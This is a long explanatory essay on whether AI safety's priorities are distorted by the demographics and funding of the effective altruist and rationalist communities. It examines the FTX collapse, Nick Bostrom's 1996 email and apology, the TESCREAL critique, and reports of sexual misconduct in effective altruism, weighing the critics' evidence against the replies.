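# Effective altruist and rationalist controversies as evidence that AI safety is distorted by who takes part in it

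## The demographic critique and the collapse of FTX

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its best-known branch deals with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. That branch developed within the overlapping effective altruist and rationalist communities, and most arguments about who takes part in AI safety are about those communities.

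Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It started among philosophers in Oxford around 2010, and its standard example of a good donation is still the insecticide-treated bed net. The rationalists are an online and Bay Area community, formed around the site LessWrong, that studies clear reasoning. They took up AI risk early, largely through the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many effective altruists came to share this concern through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. On this view, if the future could hold vast numbers of people, even a small cut in the chance of extinction may be worth more than anything else a donor can fund. EA went on to supply much of the money and many of the people in AI safety.

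The demographic critique holds that a narrow group, mostly white, male and tied to Silicon Valley, set AI safety's priorities and distorted them. It contains three claims:

1. The group is narrow.
2. Its narrowness shapes what it tolerates or overlooks.
3. This distorts AI priorities, so that speculative disasters get attention and money that harms happening now do not.

A scandal may show that a community trusted the wrong person without showing that it picked the wrong problem, so each claim needs its own evidence.

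The journalist Dylan Matthews made an early version of the demographic critique in Vox in 2015, after a weekend at an EA conference on Google's campus. Matthews, who was sympathetic to the movement, described a very white and very male crowd with many tech workers, and worried that computer scientists had convinced one another that computer science research was the best way to save the world. A recent version comes from close to the field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) argues that AI safety people worked for years behind closed doors with executives and policymakers, while those who feel AI's effects first (new graduates looking for work, women humiliated by deepfakes, content moderators in Nairobi) had almost no part in that work. Anton Leicht, a commentator whom Transformer interviewed, disagrees. Leicht thinks the field's best asset is its credibility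 as a body of experts, and that a popular movement built on everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk.

### How narrow the group is

The movement's 2024 survey of itself drew 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their sex or gender, 68.8% were men and 26.3% women; 75% of respondents identified as white and 10.3% as Asian. The share of men has changed little since 2018, although the most recent joiners were considerably more diverse in both sex and race. The movement's true make-up is unknown, so nobody can say how representative the sample is.

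Location fits the stereotype less well. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss reported that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States and 13.5% in the United Kingdom. Only 6.7% lived in London and 5.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area, and most lived outside the major hubs. But not all members have equal influence. In Oxford, 72% of respondents placed themselves in the top tier of engagement, compared with 24% in the United States, so the most engaged members are probably more geographically concentrated than the membership overall.

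The evidence on AI safety researchers is rougher. Transformer reported that women are "few and far between" in the field, particularly in technical roles, and its reporter described a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race as mostly men and nearly all white. Whether these proportions are unusual depends on the comparison population. Women earn a little over a fifth of computer science degrees in the United States, so a technical field that recruited at random from computer science graduates would also be mostly male. A third of the survey's respondents live in continental Europe, where most countries have large white majorities. Elsey and Moss warn against reading much into such comparisons, because income and education also affect who joins.

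The group is narrow, more clearly by sex and education than by race or location. Almost 30% of the respondents who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. Critics had been calling the group narrow for years when the collapse of FTX gave them something much more concrete to criticize.

### FTX and the argument from money

Sam Bankman-Fried, then EA's most famous donor, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its customers' deposits went secretly to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned and that Caroline Ellison ran. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. His lawyers argued his appeal in federal court in November 2025.

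Sam Bankman-Fried's longtermist grant programme, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and had committed more than $100 million by that summer, to AI safety among other causes. It paid for research groups, retreats, prizes and start-ups. The fund's staff resigned within days of FTX's collapse, and the bankrupt estate later tried to recover money from some of the recipients, including Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong.

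On 30 November 2022 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, published the best-known attempt to turn the scandal into an argument about AI. Her article, Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), runs roughly as follows:

- EA is an "overwhelmingly white male group based largely out of Oxford University and Silicon Valley".
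- Its members have concluded that the world's most pressing problem is to prevent an apocalypse caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its careers service sends people to work on that.
- A few billionaires, among them Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, pay for institutes, companies and student groups devoted to the same idea.
- Research priorities follow the funding. OpenAI, which Musk and Thiel backed in the name of beneficial AGI, released the language model GPT-3 and set off a race to build larger ones.
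- Those models spread hateful text, disinformation and stereotypes, and marginalised groups bear the cost.

Gebru writes that Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $704 million in a single year, mostly from EA billionaires. The total is right, but Anthropic raised it across two years, announcing $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of it came from FTX and Alameda, so "mostly" holds on Bankman-Fried's share alone. That money, however, was an investment that bought shares in a company that expected to make money. Gebru also cites $100,000 in best paper awards at an AI safety workshop sponsored by the Future Fund at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. She took that figure from the workshop's own advertising. It is tiny next to the Anthropic money, but arguably better evidence for her point, because an unusually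 large prize is a direct attempt to change what academics work on.

Other steps in the argument are weaker. Thiel and Musk spoke at EA conferences, and Musk called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, but this does not show that EA was responsible for their investments. Nor does the article show that OpenAI built GPT-3 because of its donors' beliefs about extinction, since commercial rivals had strong reasons to build the same thing. The article opens with the group's sex and race, but its argument barely relies on them after the first paragraph. Every later step would apply equally well to a more varied set of billionaires with the same beliefs in the same position.

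Some effective altruists were simply annoyed. One reader who reposted the article on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site, wanted a database of "misinformation" about EA. Another answered that this would look paranoid and that EA was in some ways "essentially an elite movement" anyway, which does little to rebut the charge of narrowness. A third gave the most important reply, arguing that Gebru was right about the harms of present AI systems but wrong to think that investors' financial interests had taken over safety research. That commenter thought the best way to prove her wrong was to work on the harms she described.

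### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

In March 2023, critics got stronger evidence for the separate claim that the movement's narrowness made it overlook things. Charlotte Alter reported in TIME that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had warned several EA leaders about him, starting in 2018. They described dishonesty, sloppy accounting and contempt for ordinary business controls at Alameda. The leaders kept taking his money and letting him benefit from their reputation.

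The usual defence is that one donor committed the fraud and nobody in EA outside his companies knew of it. This seems correct as far as the crime goes. FTX did not exist until 2019, so the first warnings about him cannot have been about stealing from its customers. Large venture capital firms and a Canadian pension fund, none of them effective altruists, also invested in FTX after looking at its business. But the defence does not answer the charge in TIME's report, which was poor judgement about a man whom colleagues had called untrustworthy.

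The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that runs EA's main conferences and the EA Forum, led a related charity through the crisis. In 2026 the chief executive said that "we, as a community, extended trust too easily and too fast", and that tens of millions of dollars and years of people's work were lost as a result. The same person has also written that many EA organisations went to an extreme in preferring people who shared their values to people with expertise. This is a plausible explanation for the poor judgement about Bankman-Fried, whom effective altruists trusted because he talked like one of them. On this account the movement's narrowness did contribute, but it was a narrowness of belief and friendship. The people who raised the alarm at Alameda came largely from the same movement, and nothing in the episode suggests that sex or race determined who listened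 to them.

### What happened to the priorities when the money went

If donors distort AI priorities, and FTX's money was keeping AI risk near the top of the list, then AI risk should have become a lower priority once the money was gone.

Interest in AI safety rose after FTX collapsed. EA's surveys have asked members to rate causes since 2015, and *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, by Ballan, reports that only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily in the ratings for as long as the surveys have included them. By 2024, about 70% of respondents called AI risk a top or near-top priority. New organisations also kept forming, including METR and Apollo Research, which both date from 2023 and test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 31 staff at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. At the three main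 machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

This counts against the idea that Bankman-Fried had bought the field's agenda, but it is a poor test of the wider idea that rich donors shape that agenda. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day Gebru's article came out, and interest in every kind of AI problem jumped. Anthropic also kept the largest sum, $500 million, and the FTX estate sold the shares to other investors in 2024. Most importantly, the remaining donors thought much as Bankman-Fried had, so losing him cannot show what the field would look like without such donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

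There is some evidence that funders steer research within AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which a close-knit group of EA-aligned donors pays for the training programmes, and researchers, grantmakers and AI company staff share offices and houses and sometimes sleep together. (One of those donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, "misguided", and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. Hendrycks is a party to that dispute, but his complaint is notable because he takes extinction risk seriously. Insiders also defend these close ties. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that working with people you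 know is quicker than vetting strangers, and speed matters a great deal to anyone who expects superhuman AI within a few years.

The most direct evidence on demographics comes from the cause ratings, which about 1,850 people filled in. Women and non-binary respondents rated climate change, mental health and global poverty somewhat higher than men did, as the critics would expect. But Ballan reports that these differences were small compared with the effect of engagement, and that people more deeply involved in EA rated AI risk higher regardless of their demographics. If the gender differences stayed the same, balancing the sexes among EA's members would change the average ratings only slightly.

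A critic could fairly reply that the survey reaches only people who joined, and that someone who found the whole outlook alien would have stayed away or left. The strong effect of engagement might also mean that the community persuades its members to adopt its priorities, or equally that people who already worry about AI get more involved. A single survey is not enough to establish which. Either way, immersion in the subculture predicts concern about AI much more strongly than sex does.

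The FTX collapse is good evidence about concentrated funding. One man's crime eliminated a large share of a field's budget in a week, and the same man had bought most of a leading AI company's early funding rounds. The collapse is weak evidence about demographics, and one detail counts against the demographic critique. Before the collapse, CEA paid for many people from poorer countries to attend its conferences, and it cut those grants when money became scarce.

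### Caroline Ellison and the return of the argument

The case resurfaced on 11 September 2026, when Manifund, a small charitable funding platform, announced that it had hired Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud, testified against Bankman-Fried and served a prison sentence. In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Austin Chen of Manifund explained that she had worked there since July under the pseudonym "Carol". His reasons for the hire were that Manifund needed talent, that Ellison had already built a tool that caught errors in its financial records, and that she had admitted her faults and deserved a second chance. Chen also felt "a keen debt" to the Future Fund, which had provided seed money for an earlier company of his and paid for the retreat that drew him into EA.

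The first comments were hostile, and many of the objectors were friends of the movement. One predicted that other EA organisations would suffer for it. Another asked whether Manifund had advertised the job or considered anyone else. That was a good question, because by Chen's own account he had liked Ellison's blog, invited her to a festival to meet her, and discussed a job when she came to his stall.

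CEA's chief executive then objected publicly, saying that a recent conviction for financial fraud would rule a person out of any finance role at CEA, and that Ellison had not earned a move straight from prison to a post with influence over money and philanthropy. CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes, such as recruiting booths at its events, for the foreseeable future. The chief executive also conceded that nobody runs EA and that Manifund could hire whoever it liked.

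Critics can fairly cite the hire as an example of a closed circle favoring its own members. The hire is weaker evidence against the movement as a whole, since EA's central institution publicly punished the decision. Unlike in 2018, the warnings were open and had consequences. But the people involved were again connected by a shared scene and a shared benefactor.

The hire came as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, which stood to make many EA donors far richer. A week after the announcement, Émile Torres published *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026). Torres, a philosopher who with Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of ideologies that includes EA, put first among EA's faults that it "produced" Bankman-Fried, and warned that billions more dollars were on the way. In October the New Republic ran *The Sudden Return of Effective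 Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), which presents the movement as Silicon Valley's excuse for hoarding wealth.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), by Jacob Davis, is the most careful of these pieces and examines grants rather than psychology. By his count, Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Davis argues that this breaks EA's own rule of favouring problems that are important, neglected and tractable. He says that nobody has a workable plan for making AI safe, and that a field whose leading company is worth around $1.5 trillion can hardly be short of money. He thinks the spending instead supports an insular subculture of conferences, think tanks and fellowships around the tech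 industry.

The figures are the strong part of Davis's argument, although the exact share for AI depends on the category used. Transformer counted a little over $205 million for Coefficient Giving's AI programme since January 2024. The reasoning from the figures is weaker. Anthropic's valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn from selling AI, and is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on making AI safe. Most funders also pay people who share their aims; environmental foundations mostly fund environmentalists. To show that EA's funding of its own members is damning, Davis would need cases in which funders chose worse work by friends over better work by outsiders. Still, this is a better form of the argument from FTX, because it doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong and would hold equally well if half the people on the fellowships were women.

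### Worry about AI beyond the group

One reply to the critique as a whole is that, by 2026, a great many people other than white men in Oxford and the Bay Area feared AI catastrophe. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys, all with random samples, and found more people negative than positive about AI in every one. In one of Quinnipiac's polls, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Worry about AI in general is common in both parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. These results make it hard to maintain Gebru's claim in Wired that the danger is "imagined by the privileged few".

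Public concern does not settle whether the priorities are right. The public may have picked up the fear from the people whose influence is in dispute, who have been spreading it for two decades. Expressing concern about a risk also takes little effort and doesn't show that people would put that risk first. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, and in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

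AI researchers as a whole are another comparison group, and one that better supports the critics. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 of them for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, suspecting that "a few powerful voices" dominated the public debate. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Computing is also a heavily male profession, so a gap in concern between AI researchers and the AI safety community is hard to attribute to sex.

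## Nick Bostrom's 1996 email and his 2023 apology

Two months after FTX failed, critics got a different kind of evidence from an old email about race by Nick Bostrom, one of the field's founders. Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper, and his bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people in technology and philosophy that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, repeated his institute's description of him as the most-cited professional philosopher under the age of 50. His email mattered more than an ordinary academic's would have because critics already suspected that the founders' prejudices had shaped the field.

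### The email

In August 1996, when Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics, he posted to a discussion of offensive ways of speaking on the Extropians list. This unmoderated mailing list was popular with transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. Bostrom's email, *Re: Offending People's Minds* (1996), praises "uncompromisingly objective" speech and offers an example: "Blacks are more stupid than whites." He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that he meant black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, that he might be wrong about the facts, and that he did not dislike black people. He then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear the sentence. He concluded that such bluntness would be received well on the list but badly elsewhere.

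People on the list objected to the email at the time, although Anders Sandberg, a long-time colleague of Bostrom's, later said in his defence that it had become more offensive as the culture changed. Fred Moulton (1996) complained that the sentence had been used as an example of a "truth", and suggested that anyone who wanted offensive truths should pick ones about themselves. Two days after the email, Bostrom was still defending provocative words as "the most expressive part of my language". On 30 August, Bostrom pointed out that "Blacks are" need not mean "All blacks are", in a passage that Eric Watt Forste (1996) quoted to disagree with it.

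Torres, a former longtermist, came across the email in 2022 while working on articles about longtermism and eugenics. Torres wrote to everyone in the thread, and one of them confirmed that the email was genuine. Torres also asked Sandberg, who thought it was probably genuine. Torres believes Sandberg then warned Bostrom. On 9 January 2023, before Torres published the email, Bostrom put it on his own website, including the slur, with an apology.

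### The apology

Bostrom began *Apology for an Old Email* by saying that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material, and that he feared "smear campaigns" and wanted to get ahead of them. He then repudiated the email completely, called the slur "repulsive", and said that he had apologised within 24 hours in 1996. He also wrote that the email "does not accurately represent my views, then or now". This is hard to reconcile with the email itself, where he said he thought the sentence was true, unless he was disowning only his wording.

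The rest of the document sets out what he called his actual views. He thought it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal social outcomes, sometimes including differences in "skills and cognitive capacity". He listed charities he had supported for this reason, among them GiveDirectly and the Black Health Alliance. He then asked whether genes also contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability, but declined to answer, saying that it was not his area of expertise, that he had no particular interest in it, and that he would leave the debate to people who knew more.

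The passage on eugenics is the longest. Bostrom rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" and condemned the atrocities committed in its name. But he noted that bioethicists sometimes use the word for things like genetic screening of embryos, which is established practice in Britain and the United States. He favoured wide parental choice here, including some enhancements, and referred readers to his own papers.

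The passages on genes and eugenics drew the most criticism. The email had mentioned IQ but not genes, so Bostrom himself introduced the most inflammatory version of the claim in his apology, and then left open whether it was true. Many readers concluded that he still believed it. The passage on eugenics baffled people who did not know that Torres was writing about the subject. It makes sense as self-defence, but it referred black readers who were looking for an apology to writing on human enhancement.

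A non-expert who declines to judge a scientific question is usually being careful, but Bostrom could have reported the evidence on this one without claiming any expertise. In 1996, the year of the email, an American Psychological Association task force confirmed that Black Americans score lower on average than white Americans on IQ tests. It added that nobody knew the cause and that a genetic explanation had no direct support.

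Evidence since then has favoured environmental causes. Genes account for a good part of the differences between individuals within a population, but this does not explain why two populations differ. Seed from the same packet grows taller in good soil than in poor soil. One member, commenting on a statement by the Centre for Effective Altruism, listed some of the main findings. The gap shrank by about 5 points in 30 years. One study found that adoption from a poor family into a rich one raised scores by 12 to 18 points. The whole population's average score rose by 18 points in 50 years, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

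Geneticists can now add up the many DNA variants that correlate with test performance, but these totals partly reflect environment and predict poorly outside the mostly European populations used to build them. A small group of researchers still argues, without good evidence, that genes contribute to the gap.

### Oxford's investigation and the end of the institute

The university opened an investigation and, as EdCentral reported, condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible". It reached its finding on 10 August 2023. The public knows the finding from an excerpt Bostrom added to his apology, in which the university told him "we do not consider you to be a racist" and accepted the apology as sincere. Bostrom chose the excerpt, and it has an ellipsis in the middle, so readers can't tell from it whether Oxford also criticised him. But the quoted words are unambiguous, and misquoting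 his employer about this would have been a strange risk.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed eight months later, on 16 April 2024. It attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. By its account, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The freeze began at least two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have caused it. The email might have made the faculty less willing to relent in 2023, but no public evidence shows this, and the university gave no reasons when it closed the institute.

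### Torres's case

Torres accepts that a single statement should not define a person's life. In *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (Truthdig, 23 January 2023), Torres treats the email as background to what Bostrom wrote afterwards. Torres relies mainly on Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which lists "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity. "Dysgenic" is the opposite of "eugenic", and the worry is that less intelligent people will have more children until humans become "a less brainy but more fertile species".

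In 2017 Bostrom and Sandberg repeated that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many societies. They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which relied partly on the lower test scores and larger families of nonwhite Americans. Torres points out that people once used the same worry to justify immigration limits, bans on interracial marriage and the forced sterilisation of about 20,000 people in California.

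This is good evidence that Bostrom kept returning to a subject with an ugly history, but weaker evidence that he still held the view in the email. The 2002 passage that Torres quotes does not mention race, and Torres infers a racial meaning from the lower birth rates of white people at the time. Torres also leaves out Bostrom's caveat, included in Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, that the trend might not hold or that genetic engineering might let parents have more intelligent children. Torres writes that the email said black people are less intelligent for genetic reasons, but the email did not give a genetic explanation.

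Torres's larger claim is about the people around Bostrom. Scott Alexander, a widely read rationalist blogger, wrote in a leaked email that "human biodiversity" was "probably partially correct". People who believe that racial groups differ in intelligence for genetic reasons use this label for their view, which critics call scientific racism. The view came up again in the 2024 dispute over the Manifest conference. Sandberg had drawn on *The Bell Curve*, Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein's 1994 book on intelligence and class, for figures linking IQ to poverty and crime. William MacAskill, EA's best-known philosopher, accepted a book endorsement from the podcaster Sam Harris, who had defended Murray.

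Torres concedes that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds such views, but claims that some of the movement's most influential members "expressed, promoted or at least tolerated" them. In a follow-up, Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres accuses leading longtermists of "comfort with, and tolerance of" these attitudes. These terms cover very different conduct. Alexander's email expresses partial agreement with the view. Taking a blurb from Harris is tolerance at most, and a busy author might do it without looking into his opinions on IQ.

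### The reaction on the EA Forum

The movement's response is a better test of what it tolerates. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) posted a single paragraph affirming that "all people count equally" and condemning Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". One of the most popular of the 155 comments objected that CEA was pretending to speak for the community, and that equal worth was not a core belief of EA, since animals or artificial minds might well matter to different degrees. Another member found this obtuse and begged the objectors to "just take the L". The person who wrote the paragraph for CEA later explained that it was first written as a quote for journalists, and that it had been a mistake to post it on the forum but not to say something.

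Some members were plainly hurt. One wrote in *A Personal Response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* that the email would have been offensive in the 1990s too, called the apology "defensively couched", and found debates about race and IQ too distressing to join in the comments. Elsewhere, a member argued that influential philosophers' uncertainty about race and IQ hurt black effective altruists and would make the movement less diverse.

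Others thought the apology was fine. A black Nigerian member living in Britain replied that the affair had slightly raised their opinion of Bostrom, because he had not swapped his real beliefs for more acceptable ones. Another member thought Bostrom had nothing to apologise for and blamed whoever had dug through the archive.

A few defended the genetic explanation. One cited a survey in which 84% of intelligence researchers thought that genes were at least partly responsible for the gap. Another member criticized the survey, pointing out that only 265 of 1,345 people had responded, that just 86 had answered the question about black and white Americans, and that the respondents had rated the blog of Steve Sailer, a writer known for his views on race, as the most accurate source on intelligence research. One commenter claimed that belief in human biodiversity was "quite common the deeper you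 go into the community". If true, this would support Torres's argument more than anything in the Truthdig article, but the commenter gave no figures.

In one exchange, a member could not see how a movement that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on helping people in Africa, could have a racism problem. A GiveDirectly donor from outside the movement answered that someone can believe a race inferior and still send it aid. The donor was right, so EA's record on malaria nets does not settle whether it has a racism problem. Torres is right that the movement tolerated such views, at least in that its main forum let people argue for them. But members attacked those views in the same threads, and the movement's central institution had condemned Bostrom before Torres's article appeared.

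### From eugenics to artificial general intelligence

Gebru's Wired article had been mostly about money. In April 2024 she and Torres published a paper in the journal *First Monday* that used the history of eugenics to make a claim about AI. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, argues that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition" and that the old prejudices remain widespread among the people building it.

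*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, outlines Gebru and Torres's argument. They argue that twentieth-century eugenicists, including Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society, developed transhumanism. The other six ideologies have close ties to it and share many of its people and its preoccupation with IQ. Much as in Wired, the argument is then that billionaires' money (tens of billions of dollars, by Gebru and Torres's count) led to the race for AGI and its harms, while talk of existential risk lets the companies present themselves as guardians of safety. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working on AGI subscribes to the ideologies.

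They also make the engineering argument that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should and should not be used for. This may be their best point, and it doesn't depend on the character of the first transhumanists.

Ozy Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the acronym describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not special and that the future will get very strange very soon. But Brennan argues that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because whether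 people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within 30 years.

Brennan does not address the part of the charge about eugenic ancestry and Bostrom's email. Whether a powerful AI would escape human control still depends on how such systems work, not on Julian Huxley's opinions. The ancestry is more relevant to what people hope AGI will bring, since the idea of a superior successor to humanity resembles the eugenicists' idea of a superior human. Brennan makes a partial concession here too, writing that the discussion of the future should include more people who didn't obsessively read science fiction at 16.

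### What would make this an argument about demographics

The argument so far is about where ideas came from. To support the demographic critique, a critic would also have to show that these attitudes survived because the group was mostly white and male, and that the attitudes changed the group's judgement about AI.

Jacobin's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* (2023) uses the email in a case against elite universities. But Bostrom wrote it to strangers on the internet when he was a student in London, years before he had an institute at Oxford. The Extropians list is a likelier explanation. He might well have found his sentence harder to write if the list had had more black members, although the Nigerian member's defence of him shows that race doesn't reliably predict people's views on such things.

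The link to AI priorities is harder to make. Extinction would kill people of every race, so fearing it doesn't require a belief in racial differences. A critic could argue that a subculture that prized IQ above everything was bound to overestimate what a very intelligent machine could do. This hypothesis is reasonable, and it would help explain why AI researchers in general worry less about extinction than the AI safety community does. But a more varied group could hold the same belief about intelligence.

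The email may have had a more direct effect on who takes part. *Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”*, the post that shared the apology on the forum, raises the concern that such episodes would make people reluctant to get more involved and would put off donors. If black newcomers read those threads and left, the group became less diverse, but there is no count of such departures. Recent joiners are more diverse than longer-standing members, but this could be because people from minorities leave sooner than everyone else.

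## Reports of sexual misconduct in effective altruism

Critics argue more directly from who belongs to the group in this episode than in any other. On 3 February 2023, less than a month after Bostrom's apology, TIME published an investigation in which seven women connected with EA described sexual misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to assault. TIME was one of many outlets then scrutinising EA because of FTX. The women said that the group's make-up had put them at risk, whereas Bostrom's critics had to infer from an old email what the people around him tolerated.

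### What the women described

The magazine interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations control the best jobs in EA. Reporters checked their accounts with others involved in the incidents, with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against messages and documents from the time. Much of the alleged abuse happened in the Bay Area, and some in three other states and abroad.

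This kind of checking gives us more reason to believe that the incidents happened, but it can't show how common such incidents are, because the reporters went looking for people who had experienced them.

The women blamed several features of the movement:

- **A large male majority.** This is a purely demographic cause.
- **Men's control of jobs and funding.** This is partly demographic, but a few powerful gatekeepers would be a risk whatever their sex.
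- **Polyamory**, or having several relationships at once with everyone's consent. Several women said that older, influential men used it to recruit younger women. This is a matter of culture.
- **Overlap with the rationalists.** The rationalists' ties to the tech industry are demographic. Their habit of treating discomfort as irrational, which some of the women also blamed, is not.
- **The mixing of work, housing and romance.** This is about how people organise their lives.

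Arithmetic supports the first cause. EA's survey respondents include about 2.6 men for every woman. If the same small share of men harass women in every community, and each of them harasses the same number of women, a woman in EA would experience 2.6 times as much harassment as a woman in a group with equal numbers of men and women, even if EA's men were no worse than average. But the same calculation applies to a computer science department or an engineering firm, so it doesn't show anything peculiar to EA.

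UnHerd used the investigation to make a different argument based on the movement's makeup, about what happens when most members are more interested in ideas than relationships. That argument concerns personality, so it could also apply to a group of women.

Polyamory caused the most argument inside the movement. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, one of the seven women, had complained on the EA Forum in November 2022 about pressure to join polyamorous groups. One commenter called her post bigoted, and she took it down. After the investigation, some members wanted EA to discourage polyamory and casual sex within the community. *Consent Isn't Always Enough* (2023) describes the objection that what consenting adults do is nobody else's business. But consent is hard to judge when one person can affect the other's career, and this is just as true of monogamous couples.

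### The calculation in the shared house

One case took place in a San Francisco house where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 a woman accused the man who co-led the house of sexual misconduct, and his female co-leader said that she had had a bad experience with him too. He denied both allegations. The residents discussed this in a shared document, where one asked how to live with someone who had an X% chance of having done something horrible. Another replied that 1–10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which implied a 27–96% chance of living with someone who had done something horrible.

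The resident seems to have reasoned as follows. If a fraction *p* of people have offended, the chance that a randomly chosen person has not is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* people has is (1 − *p*)^*n*, assuming that one person's being an offender doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that at least one of them has is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Both figures fit a group of 31. The formula gives 1 − 0.99^31, or 27%, for *p* = 0.01 and 1 − 0.90^31, or 96%, for *p* = 0.10. A group of 30 would give 26% for *p* = 0.01, and a group of 32 would give 97% for *p* = 0.10.

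The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't evidence of whether this man was guilty, because the result would be the same for any 31 strangers, even if nobody had accused anyone. The residents needed the probability that this man had offended, given that two women had reported him.

Bayes' rule gives that probability. It converts the base rate to odds, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the reports are if he is guilty than if he is innocent. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If such reports were 50 times more likely when the man is guilty (an invented figure), the odds would become 50 to 19, a probability of about 72%. The residents' calculation left out the reports, which were the only evidence about him in particular.

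The house then brought in a mediator. Both women remembered the mediator casting doubt on the accuser and worrying about the man's career. The mediator told TIME that she believed the women but disputed their accounts of what she had said. The man eventually stepped down as co-leader.

### How the movement replied

Julia Wise, who handled complaints at CEA, had received about 20 a year for seven years, ranging from reports of uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She agreed that harassment happened, but asked how anyone could tell a problem with EA from a problem with the Bay Area or with society in general. EA has no membership list, so nobody knows the rate of complaints per member.

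Writing for CEA's community health team, Wise objected that the article misrepresented how the team and the movement respond to such behaviour, and that the team had no chance to explain what it had already done. In some cases it had banned the accused man years earlier, in others it had offered help and received no reply, and some cases it had never heard of. The team believed that one of the men was someone it had banned almost five years before, who had since become a critic of the movement. Wise also clarified that her earlier advice to give people a "second or third chance", which the article had quoted, was about people who made inappropriate comments, not people who committed assault.

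*Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), from Vox's Future Perfect, was written by a member of the movement who found the stories "horrifying and infuriating". It points out that such stories usually feature an institution that ignored warnings or covered something up, but that EA is a loose community and CEA has authority over only part of it. In the case of the San Francisco house, CEA refused to admit the man to its conferences but couldn't make him move out.

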